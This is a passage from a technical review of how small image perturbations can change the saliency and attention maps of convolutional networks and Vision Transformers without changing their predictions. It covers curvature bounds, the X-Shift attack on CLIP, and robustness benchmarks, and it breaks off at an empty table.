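The two-pixel maximum fits this form, because for non-negative pixel values it equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$.

The dimension argument can be repaired by using two units. Suppose that both units have the same output weight and receive the same total input, and that their patterns are perpendicular, with every entry equal to $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$. The patterns then differ in sign on half the pixels. Changing only those pixels, each by $\varepsilon$ towards the first pattern, raises $w_1\cdot x$ by $\varepsilon\sqrt d/2$ and lowers $w_2\cdot x$ by the same amount. To first order the score does not change, but the mixture of patterns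 shifts from one to the other by an amount that grows with $\sqrt d$.

This growth depends on how one measures the budget. When every pixel may change by $\varepsilon$, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so the attacker can take a longer step in a larger image. Under a fixed limit on Euclidean length, the $\sqrt d$ disappears from both models. The experimental support is also weak, because the comparison between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet changed both the network and the image size. Higher dimension probably helps the attacker under a per-pixel budget, but the original argument doesn't establish this.

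### The angle between the two directions

To change the map while preserving the prediction, an attack also needs the direction that most changes the map to differ from the one that most changes the score. Ghorbani and colleagues compute both directions for a two-layer network whose hidden units have mutually perpendicular weight vectors. The gradient changes fastest along the single weight vector with the largest value of $|v_j\varphi''(w_j\cdot x)|\,\lVert w_j\rVert^2$. The score changes fastest along the gradient, which is a weighted sum of all the vectors. If $h$ units contribute equally to the gradient, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is $1/\sqrt h$, so the angle is 45 degrees for two units and about 84 degrees for a hundred.

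They then replaced the ReLUs in their convolutional network with softplus and retrained it. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they measured the angle between the direction of steepest change in the map and the direction of steepest change in the score, and they concluded that the two can be orthogonal.

An angle close to 90 degrees is not very remarkable here, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and two random directions in a space of that size usually lie within about two degrees of a right angle. The result is useful because it shows that real networks, or at least this small one, differ from the one-unit model. In that model the angle is zero, so an attacker could not change the map strongly without also pushing hard on the prediction.

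### Surfaces of equal output

Dombrowski and colleagues described the argument geometrically. The images with the same score as $x$ form a surface with one dimension fewer than the space of images, like a contour line on a hillside. Height stays constant along a contour line, but the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest ascent, is perpendicular to the line and so turns wherever the line bends. For the two-pixel maximum, the contour line at height 1.00 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1), and the two points in the table lie 0.01 from the corner on either side.

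To ignore changes in the gradient's length, Dombrowski and colleagues define the map as $n(x) = \nabla S/\lVert\nabla S\rVert$. The speed at which $n$ turns along the surface depends on the surface's principal curvatures. A sphere of radius $r$ has two, both equal to $1/r$, while a cylinder has $1/r$ around its girth and 0 along its length. A surface of equal output in $d$ dimensions has $d-1$ of them, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the one with the largest absolute value. For two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface, the theorem is

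$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus, $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $d_g$ is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest route within the surface. In the two-pixel example, the geodesic distance around the corner is 0.02, compared with 0.014 in a straight line. The difference can be far larger on a strongly curved surface, so two images that look identical may be far apart along the surface and have very different maps.

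The proof has four steps:

1. Bound the Hessian by $\beta$ times a sum of products of the layers' weight norms.
2. Express the curvature of the surface as the Hessian, restricted to directions within the surface, divided by the length of the gradient.
3. Assume that this length never falls below some $c > 0$, which gives $|\lambda_{\max}| \le \beta C$.
4. Add up the turning of $n$ along the shortest route.

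The second step fixes the weakness in the simple Hessian argument. A single unit $\varphi(w\cdot x)$ may have a large Hessian, but its surfaces of equal output are flat planes perpendicular to $w$, because the function curves only along $w$, a direction that changes the output. Dividing by the gradient's length also matters, because a small addition is enough to change the direction of a short gradient.

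The factor $\beta$ in the proof reflects how sharply the network's contour lines can bend. In the softplus version of the two-pixel maximum, the contour line's curvature where it crosses $x_1 = x_2$ is exactly $\beta/\sqrt2$, or about 7 for $\beta = 10$ and 71 for $\beta = 100$. As $\beta$ grows, the contour line approaches that of the ReLU network, which has a corner where the curvature is infinite. The low-$\beta$ defence relies on this relationship between $\beta$ and curvature.

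### How much the bound guarantees

The theorem requires a softplus network, a gradient that does not vanish near the image, and a connected stretch of surface around the image. The score must also stay exactly constant, whereas real attacks let it change slightly. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) drops this last condition. If the Hessian's norm never exceeds $H^*$, the gradient changes by at most $H^*$ times the length of any path from the original image to the altered one. The path can be a straight line, so the bound no longer needs the geodesic distance. However, the new bound also counts curvature that only rescales the map, so it is greater than zero even for the single unit.

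They calculate a value for $H^*$ in a fully connected softplus network with $L$ layers:

$$\lVert H\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\;\prod_{l=1}^{m}\lVert W^{(l)}\rVert^2\prod_{l=m+1}^{L}\lVert W^{(l)}\rVert$$

The weight norms multiply from layer to layer, so the bound soon becomes very large. With three layers of norm 10, the sum is 1.11 million. Two maps of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so with $\beta = 1$ and a gradient of length at least 1, the 2019 theorem would limit the change in the map only for perturbations shorter than about two millionths. Ghorbani and colleagues, who sketch a similar bound, warn that such bounds are rarely tight.

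For ReLU networks, $\beta$ is infinite, so the formula gives no finite bound. Dombrowski and colleagues instead treat the second derivative of the ReLU as an infinitely narrow spike at zero, which yields a bound that depends only on the weights. However, no bound for a ReLU network can go to zero as the perturbation does, because the gradient in the two-pixel example flips between points on opposite sides of the crease, however close they are.

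The theorems explain which properties make a map stable. They don't show how stable the maps of any particular large network are. Low curvature guarantees a stable gradient map, but a large upper bound on how much a map can change doesn't prove that it is fragile. The evidence for fragility comes from the attacks, and from experiments in which Dombrowski and colleagues trained networks to have lower curvature and found that their maps changed less under noise.

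### Later work on curvature

Integrated Gradients obeys a bound of its own, which three groups have derived in nearly the same form. Lundstrom and colleagues assume that no partial derivative exceeds $M$ and that the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, which rules out creases. If $r_i$ is the range of values that pixel $i$ can take, its score changes by at most

$$\Big(M + \tfrac12 L\, r_i\Big)\lVert\delta\rVert$$

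*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) gives the equivalent for a single unit, replacing $r_i$ with the distance from the image to the baseline. Myana, Jha and Wu obtain the same combination of slope and half the curvature when analyzing a related method in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026).

The slope term appears because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel's distance from its baseline, so changing a pixel changes its score even in a linear model. The factor of one half appears because shifting the image by $\delta$ shifts the midpoint of the path by $\delta/2$ and leaves the baseline fixed. Relative to the size of the map, curvature therefore matters about half as much as it does for the simple gradient. This compares worst cases, but it fits the finding that Integrated Gradients is harder to attack, though still far from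 safe.

Myana and colleagues attribute the strong curvature of trained networks to training objectives that place no limit on how the gradient varies with the image, and cite evidence that gradients come to resemble white noise as networks get deeper. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) point to the learning rate $\eta$, the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights. They combine two known results. First, stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, settles only where the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights is at most $2/\eta$. Second, curvature with respect to the image is at most the curvature with respect to the weights divided by a factor $c(x)$. Larger steps should therefore produce networks with more stable gradient maps.

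The result applies to averages near the end of training and requires that $c(x)$ not fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked that condition on a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. They also computed their maps from the logarithm of the class probability instead of the class score. This gives a ReLU network a non-zero Hessian inside its linear pieces, but the creases between the pieces remain.

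They describe the Hessian and the surface curvature of Dombrowski and colleagues as equivalent up to normalisation. This is true of the surface they study, the graph of the score over the space of images, but not of surfaces of equal output. The single unit, for example, has a curved graph but flat surfaces of equal output. A network with a large Hessian could therefore, in principle, have a stable normalised map.

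### Maps that the theory does not cover

All these bounds concern gradients or integrals of gradients. Dombrowski and colleagues left propagation-based methods such as LRP to future work, but expected similar results because their attacks and smoothing also worked on those methods. LRP may behave differently because it distributes relevance according to activations, which change continuously across a crease, while the slopes jump. When Dombrowski and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the pixel range to images for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average Pearson correlation between the maps before and after was 0.32 for the simple gradient, 0.53 for Integrated Gradients and 0.91 for LRP. Targeted attacks on LRP still succeeded, and no curvature bound explains why.

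The theory applies only partly to Vision Transformers. They normally use GELU, a smooth activation function, so their gradient maps have a Hessian without any substitution. Raw attention and rollout maps, however, are computed from the model's internal attention weights without differentiating the score. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that for these maps, entropy, a measure of how evenly a token spreads its attention, takes the place of curvature. Attention weights are positive and sum to one. If a layer can only produce nearly even weights, any two of its maps must be similar, whereas a layer that can put all its weight on one patch can also move all of it to another. Their proof compares every attention map that the layer's minimum entropy allows, without limiting the size of the change to the image. It therefore bounds how far an attention map can move, but does not establish whether an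 invisible change to the image can move it that far.

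## Can the attention-based maps of Transformers be manipulated too?

An attacker can in principle change an attention-based map without changing the prediction, because different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. Very few experiments have tested this directly, and the most detailed attack on a Transformer's maps targets maps that aren't based on attention.

### Different weights, same output

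An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. The attention score between two tokens is the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Since the weights depend on the queries and keys but not on the values, two tokens can have the same value vector but receive very different weights.

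Suppose the class token attends to two patches that have the same value vector $v$, with scores of 2 and 0. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is $0.88v + 0.12v = v$. If a perturbation swaps the scores, the weights swap too, and a raw attention map highlights the second patch instead of the first. The output is still $v$, so the class token passes the same information to the next layer.

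Different attention weights can give the same output even when the values differ. With three patches whose values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 1. More generally, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that with $n$ tokens and value vectors of length $d$, the weights can move in at least $n - d - 1$ independent directions without affecting the output. The 1 is subtracted because the weights must still sum to one.

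The Base Vision Transformer with 16-pixel patches has 197 tokens and value vectors of length 64 in each head, which leaves 132 such directions. With 32-pixel patches it has only 50 tokens, so the proof does not guarantee any. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so they can always move some distance along such a direction, but that distance may be very small if one patch already has nearly all the weight.

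Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In the two-patch example, it is (0.50, 0.50) both before and after the swap. They tested this on BERT, a language model whose heads also use value vectors of length 64. For texts shorter than 64 tokens, raw and effective attention were identical, and the correlation between them fell as the texts grew longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked on the token that separates sentences but effective attention did not, so the peak had contributed nothing to the output there. But effective attention can contain negative weights. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

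The proof assumes that the attention weights can be set directly. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the condition that the model's queries and keys can produce the alternative weights. An attacker who alters an image faces a stricter condition, because changing a patch's pixels changes its query, key and value together.

A token in the Base model is a list of 768 numbers, and a single head's value vector depends on only 64 combinations of them, so the token can still change in 704 directions without changing that vector. But the twelve heads together use 12 × 64 = 768 combinations, so there may be no direction that leaves every head's values unchanged. The attacker doesn't need to keep these values exactly the same, because the prediction doesn't change as long as the same class scores highest. Experiments are needed to determine whether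 a small perturbation can exploit this freedom.

### What happens in rollout and gradient-weighted maps

Rollout combines the attention of all layers, which weakens a shift in one layer but doesn't remove it. In the two-patch example, averaging with the identity matrix gives the class token a row of 0.50 for itself, 0.44 for the first patch and 0.06 for the second. Suppose that in the layer below, every token divides its attention evenly between the two patches. Multiplying the two layers' matrices gives 0.47 for the first patch and 0.28 for the second. After the swap, the figures are 0.28 and 0.47, so the order of the patches still reverses, although the gap between them has shrunk from 0.76 in the raw attention to 0.19.

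Each additional layer of even attention narrows the gap again, so a deep stack of such layers would make the rollout map almost uniform. The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found that rollout maps on ViT-B/16, the Base model with 16-pixel patches, were very stable but nearly flat and highlighted no clear location.

Gradient weighting takes account of how much each attention weight affects the class score, but its simplest version does not solve the problem in the two-patch example. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes this version, which works much like Transformer Attribution but multiplies each gradient by the attention weight itself instead of by the weight's relevance. Both patches have the same gradient, because a little more weight on either one adds the same amount of $v$ to the output. The products therefore keep the ratio of 0.88 to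 0.12 and swap when the weights swap.

The relevance in Transformer Attribution also swaps if it follows the basic LRP rule, which assigns relevance to each patch according to what it contributed. The gradient gives the attacker a second way to manipulate the map. It depends on the later layers, so curvature there can change the map even when the attention weights have hardly changed.

### Attacks that keep the prediction and attacks that change it

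Several studies have measured attention maps under PGD attacks on the model's prediction. Such tests cannot show that a map can change while the predicted class stays the same. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the attention of Vision Transformers as fragile but tests it with this kind of attack. Kurek and colleagues repeated the tests with several methods, including raw attention, rollout and Transformer Attribution.

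An ordinary attack can also miss the very shifts that an attacker on the map would want. Raising the first patch's score by a small amount $t$ changes the output by about

$$t\, a_1 a_2\,(v_1 - v_2)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the attention weights. If the values are equal, the change is zero, and an attack that follows the gradient of the classification error has no reason to alter the score. Even with different values the effect is often weak, because the product of two attention weights is small. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) reports that in pre-trained Vision Transformers the gradient through the attention weights is often much smaller than the gradient through the values. Standard attacks therefore change the weights little or not at all.

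Rollout maps can look stable under attacks that are not designed to change them. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022), rollout maps of DeiT-S, a small Vision Transformer, kept an average Pearson correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with the originals under three attacks that targeted only the prediction. The attacks typically changed a pixel value by less than one brightness level out of 255.

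*Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (Zheng, Li and Liu, 2026) and *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (2025) consider a separate threat, in which attacks on Transformers paired with explanations make the prediction itself wrong.

### A direct test of attention maps

Studies that alter raw attention, rollout or a gradient-weighted map while trying to hold the prediction fixed are very rare. Pesce and colleagues attacked ViT-B/16 without changing its predicted class, but looked only at the simple gradient, Integrated Gradients and a version of DeepLIFT. The main direct test comes from Mehrpanah and colleagues, who needed a measure of sensitivity to compare ways of training a model. For each image they searched for the perturbation that solves

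$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\; \left\lVert \frac{I(x)}{\lVert I(x)\rVert} - \frac{I(x+\delta)}{\lVert I(x+\delta)\rVert}\right\rVert - \gamma\,\lVert \ell(x) - \ell(x+\delta)\rVert$$

Here $I$ is the map and $\ell$ is the list of class log-probabilities. The first term is 0 if the two maps have the same pattern, and 1.41 if they share no highlighted patch. The second term penalises changes in the output.

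The table shows average results over 500 images for models with ordinary softmax attention and no special training. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and STL-10 consists of 96 × 96 pixel photographs. Attention flow treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each patch to the class token.

| Map | Imagenette, ViT-B/16 | STL-10, ViT-Tiny | CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny |
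|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

On CIFAR-10, all four kinds of map changed greatly. A value of 0.91 corresponds to an angle of 54 degrees between the old and new maps, compared with 8 degrees for a value of 0.14.

The limit on perturbation size probably accounts for part of the difference between the datasets. Mehrpanah and colleagues standardised the pixel values to a standard deviation of 1 and set the perturbation radius to 1. If the radius is Euclidean, like the norms in their objective, it is about 1/55 of the length of a typical CIFAR-10 image but only 1/388 of the length of a 224 × 224 Imagenette image. Changing every pixel value in the Imagenette image by 8 brightness levels, a common limit in other studies, would make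 a perturbation roughly fifty times as long.

A viewer might also notice more change than the low Imagenette values suggest. Attention in that model was almost uniform. In a uniform map of 196 patches, tripling the score of one patch produces a value of just 0.14, but software that stretches the colours from the lowest score to the highest would show that patch as the only bright spot. In an example from Mehrpanah and colleagues, the attention collapses onto a single patch after the attack.

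Their results also support the entropy argument from the previous section. Across training runs with different learning rates, models with more concentrated attention had more sensitive maps. This is a problem for users because a map has to be concentrated to single out part of an image.

Mehrpanah and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.0001, which makes the penalty for changing the prediction tiny. If two classes exchanged probabilities of 0.99 and 0.005, the predicted class would change, but the objective would fall by less than 0.001. Their results don't include the number of images that kept their predicted class. The experiment shows that small perturbations can change attention maps substantially, at least on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't establish how often they do so without changing the predicted class.

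### X-Shift: redirecting the maps of CLIP

Babadi and Karimipour's X-Shift attack on CLIP enforces the original prediction more explicitly. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. It classifies an image by choosing the class name whose vector is most similar to the image's class token. To make a map, Babadi and Karimipour compare each patch's vector with the vector for one phrase. In their first example, the attack targets the phrase "ground". CLIP still labels the photograph "bench", but the highlighted area moves from the bench to the background.

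The main term of the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} = -\frac1K\sum_{i\in \text{top }K} s_i \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{P-K}\sum_{i\notin \text{top }K} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity of patch $i$ to the target phrase and $P$ is the number of patches. Minimising it makes the $K$ most similar patches still more similar to the phrase and the others less so. A second term penalises any loss of confidence in the original class. A third pushes every patch to match the target phrase better than any other class name, and a fourth is meant to sharpen the map. X-Shift is also a sparse attack, so it limits how many pixels can change.

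The published formulas contain inconsistencies. The fourth term is the negative entropy of the similarities, so minimising it would blur the map. The algorithm also steps towards a higher total loss, although the main term only works if the loss decreases. These may be misprints, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to work out which version Babadi and Karimipour ran.

They tested X-Shift on three CLIP models and three collections of photographs. The number after the slash in a model's name is its patch size in pixels. The table gives the intersection over union of the top-k patches before and after the attack, so lower values mean a larger change.

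| CLIP model | ImageNet | MS-COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The overlap fell to between 0.45 and 0.55 on ImageNet but stayed between 0.73 and 0.87 on Flickr30k. Intersection over union makes these changes look larger than top-k overlap would. Two sets of equal size with an intersection over union of 0.45 share 62 per cent of their patches, and at 0.87 they share 93 per cent. So on average, most of the highlighted patches stayed highlighted even in the best case for the attacker. The appendix defines the overlap using the map for the target concept. If the table follows that definition, its values are for the "ground" map, but a user checking the label "bench" would look at the "bench" map.

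No class probability changed by more than 0.004 on average in any of the nine tests. This is weak evidence that the predictions held, because the ordinary attacks in Babadi and Karimipour's comparison changed the label while moving the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061.

A likely reason is that the formula for the prediction term omits the scaling factor that CLIP normally applies to similarities. Without it, all the probabilities are nearly equal. With 80 classes, if the top class has a similarity of 0.30 and every other class has 0.20, the top class gets a probability of 0.0138 and each of the others gets 0.0125, so a shift of just 0.0013 could swap the top two classes. A count of unchanged labels would be much stronger evidence, but Babadi and Karimipour give one only for the comparison, where X-Shift kept the label in both cases, an aeroplane and a cat.

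In the same comparison, the ordinary attacks had a budget of 128/255, half the brightness range, while X-Shift had 4/255. The ordinary attacks generally disrupted the maps more than X-Shift did, as measured by intersection over union, but X-Shift had the advantage of keeping the label and using far smaller changes. The results include no random-noise baseline.

The test of the separate loss terms also has a problem. Babadi and Karimipour conclude that the main term drives the shift in the map, but they report an overlap of 0.72 without that term, 0.79 for the full attack, and 0.82 with the main term alone. The similarity to the target phrase barely differs between the three versions. These numbers don't support the idea that X-Shift can steer a map, although the example pictures do.

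X-Shift offers little evidence about attention weights, because its maps measure the similarity between image patches and text. CLIP's prediction uses only the final class token, so anything the last layer adds to the patch tokens can change the map without affecting the prediction. Raw attention and rollout don't have this particular weakness, because they use the weights through which the class token collects its information.

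Babadi and Karimipour call the attack "grey-box" and say that it needs no access to the model's parameters or architecture. However, their method uses the model's gradients, and computing those normally requires the weights. This is not a problem for CLIP, whose weights are public, but the attack could not run directly against a model that returns only labels and maps.

Transfer between models could get around that restriction. An attacker would prepare the image on a public model and use it against a private one. Babadi and Karimipour tried this among the three CLIP models, again measuring intersection over union:

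| Image prepared on | Tested on ViT-B/16 | Tested on ViT-B/32 | Tested on ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

Perturbations prepared on ViT-B/32 worked almost as well on the other two models as on the original. Those prepared on ViT-L/14 lost most of their effect when transferred, and noise alone might produce an overlap of 0.86. All three models belong to the CLIP family, so the test doesn't show whether the attack would carry over to a model trained differently.

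Babadi and Karimipour also show attacked images changing the maps of three other attribution methods, but they give only visual examples. They describe these methods' maps for CLIP as diffuse and inaccurate even on unaltered images, which makes it hard to judge how much worse the attack made them.

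## Are Transformers' maps more fragile than those of convolutional networks?

The evidence doesn't show that either family's maps are more fragile in general. Results from studies that test both families conflict, and the choice of attribution method often affects fragility more than the choice of network. X-Shift can't be used to compare the families because Babadi and Karimipour attacked only Transformers. A fair comparison would apply the same attribution method and the same perturbation to both families, use networks of similar size and training, and discard every image whose predicted class changed. Each existing study fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

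### Two attacks with opposite results

Pesce and colleagues ran their one-step attack, eXIAA, on ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16. It blends the original image $x$ with an image $\bar x$ from the class that the model ranks second, but only where the map of $\bar x$ has its highest scores. These positions are the top fraction $k$ of the pixel values with positive scores, and at each of them the new value is

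$$\hat x_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar x_i$$

With $\alpha = 0.03$, no pixel value can change by more than about 8 brightness levels out of 255. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the limit is about 38, which a viewer may well notice. Pesce and colleagues use the second-ranked class because they expect a map to be easiest to disturb where the model is most confused. In a check on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, images from that class changed the maps at least as much as images from any other class.

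The main test used photographs from 500 ImageNet classes. Pesce and colleagues measured the change by summing the absolute differences between the old and new maps and dividing by the sum of the absolute scores in the old map. The table gives this figure as a percentage for $k = 0.2$, next to the effect of Gaussian noise.

| Attribution method | α | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B/16, attack | ViT-B/16, noise |
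|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.03 | 56 | 46 | 58 | 30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 52 | 46 | 49 | 18 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 0.03 | 49 | 42 | 89 | 41 |
| Simple gradient | 0.15 | 82 | 74 | 119 | 75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.15 | 100 | 90 | 116 | 65 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 0.15 | 92 | 83 | 169 | 105 |

Pesce and colleagues conclude that the Transformer is more vulnerable. At the weaker setting, this is clearly true only for DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images. Maps from the other two methods changed by nearly the same amount on both networks, and plain noise disturbed ResNet-18 more than ViT-B/16.

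The Transformer stands out more when the effect of noise is subtracted. At $\alpha = 0.03$, the eXIAA attack changed the Transformer's maps by 27 to 48 percentage points more than noise did, compared with 7 to 11 points on ResNet-18. When the attack altered only the top 1 per cent of positive values, noise changed ResNet-18's Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than the attack did. Most of eXIAA's effect on ResNet-18's maps is therefore probably not specific to eXIAA.

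The measure also counts changes in the overall size of the scores. If a perturbation doubled every score, the measure would be 100 per cent, although the heat map would look the same. Some of the very high values for ViT-B/16 may come from such changes in size.

The procedure doesn't force the predicted class to stay the same, and blending in features of the runner-up class could easily change the prediction when the two classes have similar scores. Pesce and colleagues report that the model's confidence in its original class changed by an average of 1 to 1.5 percentage points under the weaker attacks in the table and 6 to 10 points under the stronger ones, but they don't count how many predictions changed class.

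Mehrpanah and colleagues found the opposite when they attacked simple gradient maps with the same kind of optimised search that they had used on attention maps. They tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, both trained from scratch on Imagenette. The average distance between the normalised maps before and after the attack was 0.61 for ResNet-50 and 0.11 for ViT-B/16, which corresponds to angles of about 36 and 6 degrees. The search penalised changes in the output, but with the same tiny weight as before, so it didn't guarantee that the predicted class would stay the same.

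Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Mehrpanah and colleagues ignore changes in the size of the scores, search for the worst perturbation instead of blending in another photograph, and train on ten classes instead of a thousand. Their Vision Transformer also used ReLU instead of the usual GELU and reached 67 per cent accuracy, compared with 77 per cent for ResNet-50. Neither result shows how the maps of the two families compare in general.

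### Noise tests on eight networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* is a broader study, with 13 attribution methods, eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One network, ResNet-50, is purely convolutional. The others are ViT-B/16 and six later designs that restrict attention, reduce its computation or combine it with convolutions.

Its robustness score is Max-Sensitivity, the largest change in the map across several random perturbations of an image, in this benchmark three. The paper doesn't give the type or size of the perturbations, or describe any check that the predicted class stays the same. Three random perturbations will rarely come close to the worst one, so the score measures sensitivity to noise, not resistance to an attacker.

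The next table shows average scores for five of the networks, where lower means more stable. Swin-B computes attention within small windows, PVT-v2 lets tokens attend to a coarser version of the image, and EfficientViT-B2 replaces the softmax with a linear formula that needs less computation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. RISE hides random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score the network gives the masked image.

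| Attribution method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.68 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
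| Attention rollout | – | 0.09 | – | – | – |

Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ were far less stable on ViT-B/16, where every token attends to every other, than on ResNet-50. On Swin-B and PVT-v2 they were about as stable as on ResNet-50.

For plain Grad-CAM, the gap between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 disappeared in a rerun on 100 images with a different implementation. The median was 0.24 for ViT-B/16 and 0.26 for ResNet-50, and ViT-B/16's average fell from 1.94 to 0.27. The first result therefore depended on the software and its settings. Grad-CAM remained less stable on EfficientViT-B2, with a median of 0.86.

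The rerun more strongly supported the finding that Grad-CAM++ is unstable on ViT-B/16. Its median instability was 2.03, compared with 0.19 on ResNet-50. The ViT-B/16 average was much higher, at 18.1, because a few images had extreme values, the largest being 523. The method produced no usable map for another 12 of the 100 images.

The likely cause is a division. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, whereas Grad-CAM++ gives each grid position its own weight:

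$$\frac{D_2}{2D_2 + T}$$

$D_2$ is the second derivative of the class score at that position, and $T$ is the third derivative multiplied by the sum of the activations in the feature map. Suppose $D_2$ is 0.01. If $T$ is zero, the weight is 0.5. If $T$ is −0.019, the weight is 10, and if it is −0.021, the weight is −10. A tiny change in the image can therefore reverse the sign of a large weight. The benchmark paper argues that global attention makes such near-cancellations in the denominator common by mixing contributions of both signs from all over the image. This fits the stable results on Swin-B and PVT-v2, though the paper doesn't measure the denominators directly.

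### Why rollout looks so stable

Rollout had the lowest score of any method, 0.09, but its maps were little help in locating the object. The brightest pixel fell inside the box around the object in 64 per cent of images. A random pixel would do so in about 61 per cent, because the boxes are large.

Rollout may be stable partly because it is insensitive to the class. Curvature anywhere in the network can change a gradient-based map, whereas rollout depends only on the attention weights. Suppose a perturbation shifts the evidence for "cat" from the ears to the tail by altering the value vectors but not the attention weights. A gradient-based map can reflect the shift, but the rollout map stays the same. It would stay the same even if the shift turned the prediction from "cat" into "dog", when a user would want the map to change.

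Class insensitivity is probably not the whole explanation. RISE uses the class score and still had the second-lowest score on ViT-B/16. In Mehrpanah and colleagues' attacks on Imagenette, gradient-weighted attention, which also depends on the class, was even more stable than rollout. RISE and rollout both produce low-contrast maps, which have little pattern for an attack to disrupt. On a scale where 0 means a uniform map and values near 1 mean that a few pixels have nearly all the importance, RISE scored 0.02 and rollout 0.13, while every other method scored at least 0.40.

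Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, devised a score that penalises maps for failing to change when they should. Its first part, consistency, is the average structural similarity between maps before and after an ordinary change to the image, such as a flip, a rotation or a blur. It counts only images that keep their predicted class. The second part, sensitivity, rewards a map for changing when the prediction changes, either because of the image or because the network is at an earlier stage of training. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

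$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{consistency} \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

A map that never changed would have perfect consistency but zero sensitivity, so its COSE would be zero.

Daroya and colleagues compared two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, with two Transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, on five datasets. They tested seven attribution methods, but not rollout. The Transformers had a higher average COSE for every method, largely because of their sensitivity. The convolutional networks were slightly more consistent for the Grad-CAM methods.

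The two convolutional networks also scored very differently, which the family averages do not show. With Grad-CAM++, ConvNeXt scored between 60 and 67 per cent and beat both Transformers on all five datasets. ResNet-50 scored between 40 and 45 per cent and pulled the convolutional average below that of the Transformers. A study that tested only one of these convolutional networks could have found either family better, depending on which network it used.

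### Attacks and noise on medical images

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, are stricter about keeping the prediction unchanged. They fine-tuned four convolutional networks and four Transformers on skin lesion photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Their attack, much like the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, lowers the scores of the pixels that scored highest in the original map. It changes no pixel value by more than 2/255 and keeps an altered image only if the predicted class stays the same. Each test used 100 images.

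The table gives the structural similarity between the maps before and after the attack, where 1 means identical. Each range covers the averages for four networks. AttnLRP adapts LRP to attention layers. LibraGrad modifies the backward pass through a Transformer, and Repetto and colleagues combined it with Grad-CAM++.

| Attribution method | Networks | Skin lesions | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
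|---|---|---|---|---|
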